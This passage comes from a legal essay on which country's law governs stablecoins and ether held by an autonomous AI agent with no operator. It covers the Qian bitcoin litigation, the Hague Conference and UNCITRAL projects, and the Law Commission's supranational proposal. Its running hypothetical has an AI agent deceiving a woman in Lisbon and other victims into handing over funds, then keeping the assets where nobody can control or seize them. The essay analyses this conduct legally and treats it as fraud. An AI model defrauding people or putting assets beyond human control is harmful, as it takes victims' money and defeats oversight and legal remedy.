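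These categories help a judge question a claim that an agent runs itself. An enclave wallet often begins as delegated control, in which a person lets software sign on her behalf, and the judge should ask whether she can still withdraw that permission. For a smart contract wallet, the judge should ask who can replace the contract. If the answers identify someone, the judge can again apply the Singapore test. The guide deals only with facts, however, so a judge who finds that nobody is in control still needs a legal rule for that situation.

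### Chinese law for 61,000 bitcoin

A recent English case shows how much money can depend on this choice. Zhimin Qian was behind an illegal investment scheme run by a company in Tianjin, China, and in 2014 she bought bitcoin through the exchange Huobi. She later fled to England, where authorities seized more than 61,000 bitcoin. Caixin's *U.K. Court Weighs Fate of 61,000 Bitcoins Seized in Massive Chinese Fraud* (2026) calls it Britain's largest cryptocurrency money laundering case.

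The Director of Public Prosecutions wants the bitcoin for the British state. An order of the High Court (2026) records an earlier declaration that the Director is entitled to recover it, subject to third-party claims. The investors have brought such claims under section 281 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, which lets people claim seized property as theirs. The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions -v- Ms Zhimin Qian and another* (2026) lists Li Pengfei and 2,593 other applicants in March, and by October there were about 16,000.

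The court took the governing law as a separate question to be answered first, and heard three days of argument in July. The investors, who had paid in yuan and had never owned any bitcoin, argued for English law, which might let them claim the bitcoin as property bought with their money, along with its rise in value. Qian had paid an average of about 2,815 yuan per coin. By 12 October 2026 a coin was worth about 560,000 yuan, roughly 200 times as much.

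On that day the court ruled that Chinese law governs the investors' property claims. According to Caixin's *独家｜英高院裁定钱志敏案比特币追索适用中国法 受害者或与巨额增值无缘* (2026), which is based on a copy of the judgment, the investors may now get back no more than their original money and interest. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* concludes that the ruling improves Britain's chances of keeping the bitcoin.

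The governing law and the amount the investors will receive are not yet final. Four days after the ruling, the judge gave the investors permission to appeal, according to Caixin's *6万枚比特币追索案再起波澜 四方博弈如何收场* (2026). The ruling also did not decide who owns the coins. Meanwhile, a court in Tianjin has accepted a request from Chinese prosecutors to confiscate the same bitcoin, so courts on two continents could dispose of it. EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) says that investors have six months from 13 October to join the Tianjin case.

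The result is hard to reconcile with a rule based on where tokens are now, because the British authorities hold them. But it fits several other rules equally well, since the scheme was in China, the investors paid there, and Qian bought the coins before she left. News reports of the ruling don't identify which of these connections persuaded the judge, so the ruling is weak support for any one test. The connections are less likely to point to one country when an agent commits the fraud. The Chinese investors had a known fraudster, a company in one city and a shared home country, but an agent with no operator could defraud thousands of people in different countries with no known person or company behind it.

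### The agent's USDC and ether

The same wallet in the Lisbon case produces very different answers, depending on the token and the rule.

| Rule | 120,000 USDC | 100 ether |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDROIT Principle 5 | The law named in the token's terms, if any; otherwise the law of Circle's statutory seat | Option A or B, then the court's ordinary choice of law rules |
| UCC section 12-107 | The law named in the token's terms, if any; otherwise the District of Columbia | The District of Columbia |
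| Swiss rule | The law named in the token, otherwise the issuer's registered office, if USDC counts as a claim against Circle | Doesn't apply |
| Controller's residence when she sent the USDC | Portugal | Doesn't help, as she never held it |
| Controller's residence now | No location | No location |

Of the two assets, the USDC is much easier. Circle publishes terms for it, which a judge would first have to read closely, because a clause about disputes between Circle and its customers isn't necessarily a choice of law for ownership of the token. If the terms name no law for ownership, Principle 5 applies the law of Circle's seat, probably Delaware.

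Circle also issues USDC through a French company, and the tokens are interchangeable, so nobody could tell from the agent's wallet which company issued which. Principle 5 requires a single law for all tokens of the same description but gives no rule for choosing between two issuers with seats in different countries. The American company may have issued most of the tokens, but a judge would have to invent a rule that the law of the majority issuer applies.

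Whichever law applies to the USDC, the woman has a fairly good claim to it. Many legal systems let a person who has been deceived undo a transfer, at least until an innocent buyer acquires the property. She also has an argument that victims of human fraudsters lack, because software can't own anything. If she stopped owning the tokens when she sent them, it is difficult to say who became the owner. The greater threat to her claim is another victim whose tokens are in the same wallet, since there may not be enough for both.

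The law governing the ether is harder to find, because Ethereum doesn't name one. The argument that ether has an issuer is weak. A Swiss company sold the first batch to the public in 2014, but its founders meant the company to be temporary, and the network has been creating new ether since. The woman also has to prove that the agent bought the ether with her USDC and then find a law that lets her claim what her property was exchanged for. The Chinese investors face the same difficulty with Qian's bitcoin. If the ether has tripled in price since the agent bought it, the choice of law could decide whether the woman shares in the gain.

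A judge in Washington could decide under the District's law whether someone who later bought the ether from the agent may keep it, but a judge in Lisbon has no such default. The EU has no general choice of law rule for property, and Portugal's rule is the traditional one, which applies the law of the place where the thing is. That rule works for the USDC if the judge applies it as of the time when the woman still held the key. It doesn't identify any law for the ether, so the judge would have to apply Portuguese law for lack of an alternative or stop looking for a single country's law.

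## What the Hague Conference and UNCITRAL projects cover

A judge in Portugal and a judge in Brazil could each apply their own choice of law rules correctly and still award the agent's USDC to different victims. A treaty could prevent this by requiring both judges to use the same connecting factor. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organization that dates from 1893 and has 93 members, is the main body that drafts such treaties. Its mandate, as quoted in HCCH's *Annual Report 2025*, is "the progressive unification of the rules of private international law".

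A Hague treaty would determine whether Portuguese and Brazilian judges should apply Portuguese or Brazilian property law in a given case, but it wouldn't make the two laws the same. UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, works on reducing the differences between laws. It writes model laws that states can enact to make their commercial laws more alike.

Treaties bind only the states that join them, and few states might join. The 2006 Hague treaty on securities held through banks and brokers took effect in 2017 and has three parties, according to HCCH's *International Commercial, Digital and Financial Law* (2026). A treaty rule for tokens, however good, would not help the two victims until both their countries had accepted it.

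### How the joint project with UNIDROIT ended

In 2023 the Hague Conference and UNIDROIT began jointly exploring questions left open by Principle 5, UNIDROIT's choice of law rule for digital assets. Experts met in Rome that October and agreed that the main subject should be "linked assets", meaning tokens that represent something outside the ledger, such as gold in a vault. They also wanted to examine further connecting factors, including the location of control in a completely decentralized system, and this second topic is the one relevant to an agent's ether.

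A month later the French ministries of justice and finance and France's financial markets regulator objected in a position paper, which HCCH (2024) summarizes. France thought a uniform rule was premature and feared that issuers would choose the law of a state with no proper rules on digital assets, which would harm investors. It opposed letting anyone choose the law that governs property and wanted objective connecting factors, meaning ones that don't depend on anyone's choice. It also thought UNIDROIT's definition of a digital asset was so broad that it treated very different things alike.

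In its *Update on other projects and exploratory work concerning the 2023-2025 Work Programme* (2024), UNIDROIT replied that the Principles are recommendations and cover only property questions. A state could therefore adopt all of them and still regulate every trade on a domestic exchange or with a local customer. This answers the worry about regulation fairly well, but it doesn't address France's objection to choosing the law of property, and UNIDROIT refused to reopen Principle 5. HCCH found that several other members shared France's concerns, and its governing council closed the joint project in March 2024.

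The dispute was largely about tokens whose issuer can choose the governing law. Nobody has chosen one for ether, so France's objection to such choices hardly affects it. Both sides would have needed an objective connecting factor to determine which law governs ether, and the joint project ended before anyone had settled on one.

Relations between the two organizations have stayed awkward. UNIDROIT pointed out that the Hague Conference's staff had proposed a new token project just as the joint one was ending, and that the two could overlap. The council approved the new project but stressed the need to avoid fragmentation. The same problem arose over carbon credits, where HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026) recorded "no alignment or agreement of views" with UNIDROIT on the choice of law rule. UNIDROIT (2026) gives high priority to promoting its own Principles. A Hague rule that departed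 from Principle 5 could leave states with two international models, which would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

### The Experts' Group on Digital Tokens

The new project began with an exploratory study in 2024. Its participants compared existing rules and looked at how people use particular tokens, then unanimously recommended that an Experts' Group continue the work. The council set one up in March 2025. The group met twice that year, with about 55 people at each meeting, and in November chose Neil Cohen of Brooklyn Law School as its chair.

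One of the group's two workstreams deals with electronic transferable records, which are electronic versions of documents that entitle the holder to money or goods. A bill of lading, for example, lets its holder collect cargo from a ship. A 2017 UNCITRAL model law gives the electronic versions legal effect but doesn't determine which country's law governs them.

The other workstream covers the remaining tokens, with bitcoin and stablecoins as priority cases. Securities, carbon credits and central bank digital currencies are outside the group's mandate because other Hague projects deal with them. The mandate includes the tokens that DAO members vote with, but they weren't a priority in the exploratory study.

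### Bitcoin and the search for a court

HCCH's *Experts’ Group on Digital Tokens* (2026) reports both of the group's 2025 meetings in some detail but does not name most of the speakers. The group uses Bitcoin as its test case for a token without an issuer, and what the experts said about it applies equally to ether.

At the June meeting, one expert saw no pressing need for new rules on jurisdiction, since courts were already adapting the tools they had developed for the internet. Others suggested starting with identifiable parties and their contracts, which often name a court. Another expert thought courts' main cases were unlikely to involve fully decentralized arrangements any time soon, because regulators wouldn't license entities they couldn't control.

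This last argument does not cover people who never apply for a licence. By November the group agreed that most current disputes over tokens involved fraud. A fraudster who proposes a court is unlikely to pick one convenient for the victim, and the group doubted that rules based on the parties' choice of court would suit these disputes.

The strongest case for new rules came from an expert who wanted the group to decide where a decentralized token is located. Judges have answered that question inconsistently, which matters most when a claimant can't find a person to sue and has to proceed against the asset itself.

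A rule about location could still give the case to a court that can't move the tokens. One expert asked the group to work through a hypothetical hack in which investigators can trace stolen bitcoin, nobody can identify the parties, and no court can effectively control the asset. The agent's ether in the Lisbon case raises almost the same problem, although the thief in the hypothetical presumably knows that she stole the bitcoin.

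The experts also discussed claims against persons unknown, which some countries don't allow. They agreed that courts would need to cooperate across borders, since a claimant might sue only to get information or to prepare a case elsewhere. One expert mentioned an American statute that allows broad disclosure for reasonably contemplated foreign proceedings. The woman in Lisbon might use it to get the Texas host's records before suing in Portugal.

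### Bitcoin and the search for a law

An expert at the June meeting pointed out that the earlier steps of Principle 5 let people know the governing law before a dispute arises, but its last resort doesn't. This is the principle's most important weakness for agents with no identifiable deployer. The expert suggested that the group develop rules to clarify the last resort.

UNIDROIT's representative agreed in November that the Principles leave much to national choice of law rules, which may be inadequate for tokens. The chair's note also records the representative as saying that Principle 5 doesn't cover cryptocurrencies. That is hard to reconcile with UNIDROIT's definition of a digital asset, which bitcoin plainly meets.

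The group then considered how to link a bitcoin to a country. One participant described a case in which the custodian's location determined whether anyone had property rights in a bitcoin. For coins without a custodian, the group agreed that the holder of the private key could be a relevant connecting factor. This is close to the Singapore court's test in *Three Arrows*, and neither test works when no person holds the key.

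A newer idea was to use the "last known user identified" as a fallback when there is no other connecting factor. The chair thought it could be useful. HCCH doesn't explain how it would work, but presumably a judge would trace the ledger back to somebody whose identity was known. It is the only suggestion from the meetings that seems to suit an agent without an operator, because it doesn't require anyone to control the token now.

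It has serious drawbacks, though. The governing law could change halfway through a case if an investigator identified a more recent user. A buyer couldn't work it out from the ledger, although the group wants people to be able to know the governing law in advance. The last identified user may also have nothing to do with the dispute, for instance if she only sold the agent some ether at a fair price.

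Cohen observed that choice of law rules of this kind add little unless every state applies the same connecting factor. An imperfect factor used by all courts could therefore be better than an ingenious one used by only a few. He also said that fair and predictable rules for bitcoin would require "going beyond traditional private international law rules". The Law Commission, whose staff attended both meetings, has proposed one way to do this for English courts.

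### The token or the platform

The group also had to decide whether its rules should focus on the token, or on the platform that records it and the relationships among the platform's users. The group favoured looking at the underlying issue, which, according to the chair's note, is generally the rights between the parties. Some participants wanted to include the platform because a token exists only within a system.

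Focusing on relationships makes sense for most tokens. Someone who keeps bitcoin at an exchange has a contract with a company, and that contract probably specifies the governing law. If a token represents soybeans in a silo, the court may need to decide separately which law governs the token, the right to the soybeans, and the link between them.

The approach helps much less with an agent's ether. Ethereum has no operator and no terms that all its users have accepted. Two victims who claim the same ether may be strangers, with no relationship that could point a judge to a governing law. Their dispute is about who owns the ether, so the group would still need a rule for the token itself, however good its rules for platforms were.

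### The position at the end of 2026

The group met twice more in 2026, and the two workstreams have diverged further. For electronic transferable records, HCCH reports a consensus that an instrument is desirable and feasible. The group recommends setting up a Working Group to draft the instrument, which it would prefer to be binding.

That subject was easier because paper bills of lading already have choice of law rules, and the group's guiding principle is that replacing paper with an electronic record shouldn't by itself change the result. Litigation is also rare and mostly between businesses, whereas disputes about other tokens often involve people nobody can identify.

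The group recommends continuing the token work under a new name, "Transactions and Relationships in Digitally Mediated Environments". The name suggests that those who wanted to focus on relationships rather than tokens largely prevailed. The scope is still broad, including ownership, effects on third parties, custody, insolvency, cross-border remedies and governance arrangements. Questions about using tokens to pay debts would go to a separate project on digital payments.

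The experts don't think this work is ready for a drafting group, and they leave open whether new rules are necessary. They have not agreed on a rule for tokens without an issuer. The governing council will consider the recommendations at its next meeting, which HCCH's *Upcoming meetings* lists for 2 to 5 March 2027. The Hague Conference and UNCITRAL will hold a joint session on digital trade in January, before the council meets.

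### DAOs and avatars that act on their own

The Hague Conference's staff separately monitor technologies for which they aren't drafting rules. The Conference's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) distinguishes "regulated" DAOs, which are incorporated under a state's law, from "maverick" ones, which aren't. Ooki DAO and Lido DAO are mavericks in this sense.

HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) mentions three possible connecting factors for DAOs: the location of the core developers, a choice of law written into the smart contract's code, and the place most closely connected with the DAO's activities. All three have problems when applied to an agent without an operator. The developer may be anonymous. If the code could name the governing law, an anonymous fraudster could choose the law that favored her most, a more extreme form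 of France's objection. An agent with victims in 30 countries may not have a closest connection to any one place.

The 2024 report comes closest to addressing agents without an operator in a short passage on avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds. It says new legal frameworks may be necessary if an avatar can act autonomously. Courts would need to know whether the avatar is an agent or merely a device, who controls it, and whether it has legal personality. The report says liability in tort may fall on the "underlying user", but it doesn't consider an avatar that no longer has a user.

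In March 2026 the Hague Conference's council told the staff to keep monitoring AI and DAOs, "subject to available resources". Any drafting would require a separate decision by the council. The Conference is therefore not writing a rule for autonomous agents and hasn't committed to writing one.

### Attribution under UNCITRAL's Model Law

UNCITRAL has gone further on contracts, adopting its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and publishing it with a guide for legislators in May 2025.

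According to HCCH's summary of the text, Article 5 recognizes the validity of contracts that automated systems form and perform, and Article 7 attributes a system's actions to a natural or legal person. If a wholesaler's software accepts an order without human involvement, the wholesaler can't escape the contract under Article 5 only because no human was involved, and Article 7 attributes the acceptance to the wholesaler.

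Attributing an automated system's acts to a person is sound for ordinary business because the system acts for somebody who chose to use it and benefits from its deals. Without this rule, a trader could keep the contracts that turned out well and blame the software for the rest. But the rule can only connect an act to a person whom the facts identify.

In the Lisbon case, only the releaser could plausibly count as the agent's user. The machines' owners rent out computing power and don't make contracts through the agent, and Circle issued the tokens but took no part in the deal. If the releaser still receives the profits, a court could readily say that she uses the agent to make contracts. If she let it go and takes nothing, it would be hard to call her its user years later, especially for a copy she doesn't know exists.

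The Model Law also leaves open which country's law governs an automated contract. HCCH points out that the parties may have no identifiable location and that traditional ideas about where a contract is made and performed may not fit. A Portuguese judge would still have to decide whether the law of a state that had enacted the Model Law governed the contract.

### What the woman in Lisbon gets from these texts

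If the governing law included the Model Law, her investment contract would not be void just because software made it. But her opponent would rarely benefit from arguing that it was void, and she might well prefer to have no contract. Her better claims are for deceit and for the return of her property, and neither requires attributing a valid contract to anyone.

The proposed treaty on electronic transferable records wouldn't help either, because neither USDC nor ether is an electronic version of a trade document. The treaty could matter if the agent spent her money on an electronic warehouse receipt for copper. The receipt would probably have a clear governing law, and the copper would be in a warehouse where a bailiff could seize it.

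The token work is the part that could eventually help her. The links to a country that the experts discussed, some for jurisdiction and some for the governing law, would give these results in a dispute over the agent's wallet:

| Link to a country | 120,000 USDC | 100 ether |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's location | Unknown | Unknown |
| Custodian's location | No custodian | No custodian |
| Issuer's location | Circle's seat, probably Delaware | No issuer |
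| Location of the private key's holder | No person holds it | No person holds it |
| Location of the last identified user | Portugal, for tokens traced to her | Wherever the seller was, if anyone can identify the seller |
| Claimant's home | Portugal for her, Brazil for a rival victim there | Portugal for her, Brazil for a rival victim there |

For the USDC, a treaty would mainly have to choose between Circle's seat and Portugal. Either would work, and the issuer's seat would give one answer for all the victims. For the ether, only the seller's location could lead every court to the same law, and only if somebody could find the seller. An agent that bought its ether through a smart contract might have bought it from a pool funded by hundreds of strangers.

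## Deciding a case that points to no particular country

Suppose a woman in Lisbon and a man in Brazil both claim 100 ether held by an AI agent. Ether has no issuer, nobody holds the key, and the agent bought it from a pool funded by strangers. The judge has no connecting factors left to try, but can't refuse to decide just because the choice of law rules give no answer.

The judge's next step could determine who gets the ether. Suppose the agent bought it with a mixed fund of USDC, two-thirds of it hers and one-third his. Under a law that divides mixed funds in proportion, she gets about 67 ether. Under a law that treats the first money in as the first money out, she could get all 100 or none, depending on when her tokens arrived and what the agent had bought before. Under a law that lets victims reclaim only what they lost, and not what a fraudster bought with it, neither owns any ether.

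The judge could apply the law of the court, develop special rules for cases that belong to no country, or follow the rules of the network itself.

### Applying the court's own law

Forum law, the law of the court hearing the case, is the easiest choice because the judge already knows it and nobody has to pay experts to explain foreign law. The legal scholar Andrew Dickinson has argued that existing rules leave a court with few other options, and the Law Commission accepts that his argument has force. A judge can pick a country on a very tenuous connection or default to forum law. The last step of UNIDROIT's Principle 5 also relies largely on rules the forum state has picked.

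The drawback is that a claimant who chooses the court also chooses the law. If Portuguese and Brazilian law divided mixed funds differently, each victim could sue at home and win. A defendant can normally object to the court or argue for another law, but an agent with no operator can't, so the judge may hear only from the claimant. In the Lido case, the judge noted that nobody had argued for any law but California's.

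Judges don't always apply their own country's law, even when that would be easiest. Caixin reports that, in the litigation over Zhimin Qian's bitcoin, the High Court in London rejected the investors' argument for English law, although they were suing in England. But that case involved a Chinese company and Chinese victims. The ruling suggests that forum law is a last resort, but it is little help to a judge whose case points to no other country.

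A Portuguese judge may eventually have a European rule to apply. According to EAPIL, the European Commission asked about choice of law for digital tokens in a consultation, open until 30 September 2026, on its crypto-assets regulation. A common EU rule would remove the incentive to choose between courts in Lisbon and Paris, but not between courts in Lisbon and São Paulo.

### The Law Commission's supranational approach

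In its 2025 consultation paper, the Law Commission proposed a "supranational" approach to disputes where "the law of no country would be appropriate" and the law of every country would be equally appropriate. English judges would stop looking for a single applicable law and instead develop special rules case by case. They would aim for a just outcome, subject to English public policy and to those English rules that apply whatever law governs.

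It reached that position partly by ruling out the alternatives. A fixed rule, such as applying the law of the original programmer's home country, would be certain but arbitrary. Adding a flexible fallback doesn't help if every case ends up being decided under the fallback. The Rome I Regulation, which covers contracts, falls back on the law of the country most closely connected to the contract, and a judge would have to start with that test for a trade between strangers on a decentralized exchange. A rule that told judges only to apply the most appropriate law wouldn't tell them how to identify it. An American restatement of the law adds a list of factors to such a rule, but its drafters are now working on a more predictable replacement.

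The Law Commission also argues that national laws on tokens differ too much for Savigny's method to work well. The method ignores what the chosen law says because it assumes that countries' private laws have a good deal in common. But Chinese courts have treated cryptocurrency transactions as invalid, and German law recognizes ownership only of physical things. If a judge chose German law because one of the agent's three machines is in Germany, both victims might find that they can't own ether. The Law Commission says that people in this market care less about knowing which law applies than about knowing that it will uphold their transactions.

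The most important factor under the new approach would be the parties' legitimate expectations, including how they expect the network's protocol (the rules in its software) to operate. The Law Commission rejects the slogan "code is law" and would treat the code as a fact for the judge to consider. Judges already consider other rules that aren't the governing law. For example, when they apply one country's law to a road accident in another, they can consider the local speed limit. In *Halpern v Halpern* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the parties couldn't choose Jewish law to govern their contract, because it is not the law of a state, but that a judge could use it to interpret the contract.

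For disputes over ownership, the Law Commission suggests seven factors. They give a judge only modest help with the agent's ether.

| Factor | What a judge might make of it |
|---|---|
| White papers and other public documents about the network | They explain how ether moves, but not who should get it after a fraud. |
| The property laws that the parties rely on, and forum law | She would cite Portuguese law and he would cite Brazilian law. The judge would add English law. |
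| Whether the parties chose to use the network | Both victims sent tokens from their own wallets, but because the agent deceived them. |
| Harm to outsiders | This matters if a third victim paid in ordinary money and never used a blockchain. |
| Harm to other users, including from the precedent | Small if the judge only divides the ether between victims; large if the judge wants the network to reverse transactions. |
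| Whether the remedy would be effective | Doubtful while the key is sealed in an enclave. |
| The purposes of property law, such as certainty for third parties | These favour an honest buyer if the agent has already sold the ether. |

A judge using these factors would probably divide the ether in proportion, since none of them gives either victim a better claim. That seems fair, but the factors don't require it. Another judge could stress certainty and give everything to the victim whose tokens are easier to trace.

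The Law Commission had not published its final report by early December 2026. The Commission thought it was too early to legislate because cases of this kind hadn't yet reached the English courts. For now, the approach is a proposal that no judge has to follow.

### Objections from specialists in private international law

The proposal had a hostile reception at an online symposium EAPIL held in November 2025. Many of the objections concern predictability. Burcu Yüksel Ripley (2025), in *"Supranational Approach" to the Conflict of Laws in England and Wales*, points out that nobody would know which rules apply until an English court had decided the case, and judges would need many cases to develop the rules. The Law Commission also doesn't explain how a judge would tell what is just. She doubts that the parties' expectations would help, since people usually end up in court because they expected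 different things.

In *Grounded or Groundless?*, Mammadzada (2025) adds that unpredictable results could put businesses off choosing English law. She would adapt the rule that a thing's location determines which law governs its ownership, for example by using the location of whoever controls the token or where its issuer is incorporated.

Yüksel Ripley also finds two inconsistencies in the Law Commission's reasoning. The Commission says that decentralized transactions have too many genuine connections to too many countries, but dismisses every connection it examines as tenuous. It also places a token where somebody can control it when considering which court can hear a case, but says the token is nowhere and everywhere when considering which law applies.

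Matthias Lehmann, in *Digital Assets and PIL*, objects to the name as well as the method. National courts, not a supranational body, would make these rules. English and French judges might make different ones, and no higher court could reconcile them. A claimant could therefore choose the law by choosing the court, which is also a drawback of forum law.

In a comment on Lehmann's post, Gilles Cuniberti compares the proposal to French arbitration law. France's highest court has held that no national law governs an international arbitration agreement, and French judges apply special French rules instead. French law therefore differs from most other countries' law, and most specialists outside France criticize it. Lehmann replies that the French approach probably helped make France a successful centre for arbitration, but that almost no other country copied it.

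He wouldn't rule out a similar commercial motive in Britain, which might like to attract cryptocurrency cases. The Ministry of Justice's *English Law Promotion Strategy* (2026) aims to expand the role of English law in digital assets and AI. But it was published a year and a half after the Law Commission's proposal, so it is weak evidence of the Commission's motive.

Adrian Briggs, another commentator on the post, worries that lawyers would use the proposal to argue for abandoning choice of law rules in other fields. If tokens really need special treatment, he would send those cases to a specialist court within the High Court that could publish its own rules. Claimants could then read the rules before suing, which is an advantage over waiting for judgments. But the London court's rules wouldn't bind judges in other countries, such as Portugal or Brazil.

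Cuniberti also thinks that the Law Commission missed the obvious connecting factor, the home of the parties. He writes that a digital transaction may be hard to locate, but that it always involves parties, and "these parties are located somewhere". Yüksel Ripley partly agrees. She notes that people using pseudonyms can be hard to find, but that at least some parties must be known by the time a case reaches court.

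### How well the proposal survives

These objections are convincing for most disputes over tokens, including the Law Commission's own example, in which Frank in Austria uses a decentralized exchange, regrets the result and sues Dan in England for the tokens. Erin in France claims an interest in one of them. All three people are identified and their homes are known, so a judge could apply the law of the place where one of them was at the time of the transfer. The choice might be somewhat arbitrary, but that does not seem to be a reason to give up on choosing a law.

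The agent's ether is a much better example for the Law Commission. Lehmann lists four ways to find the law for a token: the parties' choice, the issuer's place of incorporation, the custodian's location, and the home of the person in control. None works here. Cuniberti's suggestion works a little better because the two victims have homes, but those homes are in different countries.

Yüksel Ripley suggests looking to the home of the last known holder, which resembles the "last known user identified" that the Hague Conference's experts discussed. The Financial Markets Law Committee, a British body that works on legal uncertainty in finance, has proposed a version with a fallback. If nobody can find the last person known to have controlled the key, the judge would look for the last person known to have transferred the token. For the agent's ether, that person is the seller, and the fallback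 has the same drawbacks as the experts' idea.

Once these possibilities have failed, the realistic alternative to the supranational approach is forum law. Both are open to the objections that the claimant's choice of court matters and that judges in different countries may disagree. The Law Commission admits that its special rules would still be English common law, but they would require an English judge to consider Portuguese and Brazilian law and the interests of victims in both countries, instead of applying rules made for domestic fraud.

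The Law Commission also partly answers the concern about certainty by arguing that people might know in advance which country's law governed a token and still not know what that law was, because most countries are still working it out. This argument is fair for questions such as whether anyone can own ether, but it is less persuasive for dividing a mixed fund, where English judges can draw on two centuries of cases.

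Yüksel Ripley also asks what authority a judge would have for ignoring statutory choice of law rules, such as those in Rome I. The Law Commission doesn't really answer this, but the problem is smaller for the ether, because judges made the English rule on ownership and can develop it. On balance, the approach is defensible as a replacement for forum law in the few cases where no connecting factor works. If judges used it in every case involving a blockchain, they would discard connecting factors that do work.

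### What an agent and its victims can expect

The Law Commission's emphasis on expectations suits two traders who chose the same platform and read the same documents, but not a fraud by software. Even if an agent predicts in writing that it will keep the ether, that prediction isn't a legitimate expectation, and the agent isn't a party whose expectations the judge could weigh. The releaser might have expected the agent to keep its money out of reach for ever, but a judge has no reason to protect that plan.

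The woman in Lisbon probably knew that nobody could reverse a blockchain transfer. The Law Commission heard that many users willingly accept losses caused by the way the code works. But she lost her money because the agent lied to her, while the code worked as it should. A user who accepts that the ledger won't reverse a payment doesn't agree that a fraudster may keep it, just as someone who pays in cash doesn't agree to be cheated.

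A victim who never used a blockchain has accepted even less. The agent might trick a pensioner into making a bank transfer and have an accomplice convert the money to ether. She has no expectations about Ethereum's protocol, and there is no good reason to hold her to it. The Law Commission would let the judge consider harm to outsiders like her but doesn't say how to weigh that harm against users' expectations.

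Someone who honestly buys the ether from the agent at a fair price has the best claim to rely on the ledger. That buyer checked the only available record and had no way of knowing about the fraud. Many legal systems already protect some honest buyers against the original owner, so a judge could protect this one without any special theory of expectations.

### The network's own rules

Another possibility is to decide the case by the rules of the blockchain. In 2015 Aaron Wright and Primavera De Filippi coined the term *lex cryptographia* for rules that smart contracts and decentralized organizations administer themselves. As the Law Commission explains, the extreme version of this idea is that whatever the code does is correct, so nobody needs a court. Wright and De Filippi, however, thought blockchains were unlikely to eliminate governments and courts but might "shift the balance between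 law and architecture".

The extreme version favours the agent in the dispute over the 100 ether, because Ethereum's software accepts any transfer with a valid signature and only the agent can produce one. That establishes who can move the ether, but the two victims are asking who is entitled to it. If being able to move the ether made someone entitled to it, a thief who copied the key would become its rightful owner.

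Ethereum's users haven't always accepted the code's result. Most chose to override it after The DAO, while a minority who thought the code should stand continued with the old version. A judge looking for the network's rules would have to decide whether those rules include that exception, which isn't written in the code.

The main objection is that rules about ownership affect everyone, including people who never agreed to them. A chess club can make rules for its members because they joined, but it can't allow them to keep a neighbour's bicycle. Rules about ownership need some authority over people who haven't consented, which states have and a network of volunteers doesn't. The Law Commission accepts this limit, since it considers protocols relevant to people who voluntarily accept and act on them.

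Private rules can still become law over time. English courts at first resisted the customs of medieval merchants, but by the 1600s they had absorbed many of them into the common law, and Parliament later put some into statutes. Blockchain conventions, such as those on when a transfer becomes final, might follow the same path, but they would then bind outsiders because a state had adopted them.

De Filippi's later work with Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers uses the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's idea of "alegality". An alegal act challenges the way a legal system divides legal from illegal conduct, rather than simply breaking the law, so lawmakers may have to reconsider the division. The term fits an agent that holds property without being a person, because most legal systems have no category for that. The fraud isn't alegal, because lying to people to get their money is already illegal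 in Portugal and Brazil, whether a person or a program does it.

### Whether every state may claim the agent

The Law Commission uses the word "omniterritorial" to argue that no country's private law fits a wholly decentralized blockchain, but Lehmann coined it to argue that every state may regulate one. Public international law generally requires a genuine connection between a state and what it regulates, so a state that applies its rules to events abroad may be accused of acting outside its territory. Lehmann answers that a blockchain is present in every state, so each state has a genuine connection to it and to the assets recorded on it.

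The two uses are easier to reconcile than Lehmann implies. Many states can share a power to regulate, so a connection can be enough to justify regulation even if 100 other states have the same one. But a judge choosing a single law for the ether needs a reason to prefer one country, and a connection shared by all of them gives no such reason. This difference also partly answers Yüksel Ripley's complaint that the Law Commission calls the same connections both genuine and tenuous.

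Lehmann's argument applies more clearly to the agent's ether than to the agent. Copies of the ledger exist worldwide, but the agent has clear links only to the states where its machines and victims are. Another state could reasonably regulate dealings in the ether but would have a weaker case for regulating the agent's messages to a woman in Lisbon.

Conflicting orders are also a practical problem if every state uses its power. One state might order anyone who finds the key to hand the ether to victims, while another orders them to surrender it to the treasury. A host who wants to cooperate could not obey both.

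### Ships without a flag and people without a nationality

International law already deals with ships that have no nationality. A ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the jurisdiction of its flag state, where its owner has registered it, and that state can protest if a foreign navy interferes. A stateless ship has no state to protest for it, and any country's warship may board it to check its status. American courts have treated stateless ships as open to any state's jurisdiction, while some other countries require a further link, such as a treaty or harm to their own interests.

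An agent with no operator resembles a stateless ship in that no government is likely to complain if another country shuts it down. The comparison supports Lehmann's view that a missing home state leaves more states free to act. But no state has sovereignty over the high seas, whereas each of the agent's machines is in some state's territory, and that state could object to a foreign raid on its own behalf. A ship's lack of a flag also determines only which states may interfere with it, not which country's law governs ownership of its cargo.

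The treatment of stateless people is closer to what the judge needs, because it provides a substitute when the usual connecting factor is missing. Many countries, including Portugal, use nationality to choose the law for personal matters such as the capacity to marry. A stateless person has no nationality, so the 1954 UN convention on stateless persons substitutes the law of the country where they are domiciled or, if they have no domicile, where they reside.

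This works because a person is always somewhere and usually has a home. The agent's "residence" would be a fiction that the agent could change by renting another machine. The convention also exists to protect people who could not otherwise rely on a marriage or other rights they had already acquired, and an agent has no such rights. The idea of a substitute is still useful if the judge applies it to the victims. The judge could use Portuguese law to decide whether the woman has a claim to what the agent bought with her money, and Brazilian law to decide the same for the man. If both have claims, the judge still needs a single rule for dividing the 100 ether, which would have to come from forum law or the Law Commission's approach.

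Even a state with a valid claim to the ether may be unable to get it. If the court in Tianjin orders the confiscation of Qian's bitcoin, it will need the cooperation of the British authorities, who have the coins. The agent's ether is harder to seize because no government has the key. Portugal and Brazil could each declare the ether forfeit, but that would not transfer any of it.

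## Enforcing a judgment against the agent

Someone has to carry out a judgment. A bank pays a creditor from the debtor's account, and a land registrar changes an entry, because a court can punish them if they refuse. Nobody can fine or imprison software running in an enclave, so a claimant needs an order against somebody else who can stop the agent or move its assets. A few of these people could act within minutes, but others would need thousands of strangers to agree.

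### Stablecoin issuers

Circle has the most useful power. USDC consists of entries in a smart contract, and Circle can add any address to a blocklist in that contract, which then rejects all transfers of USDC to or from the address. The agent would still have its private key but could no longer use it to move the tokens.

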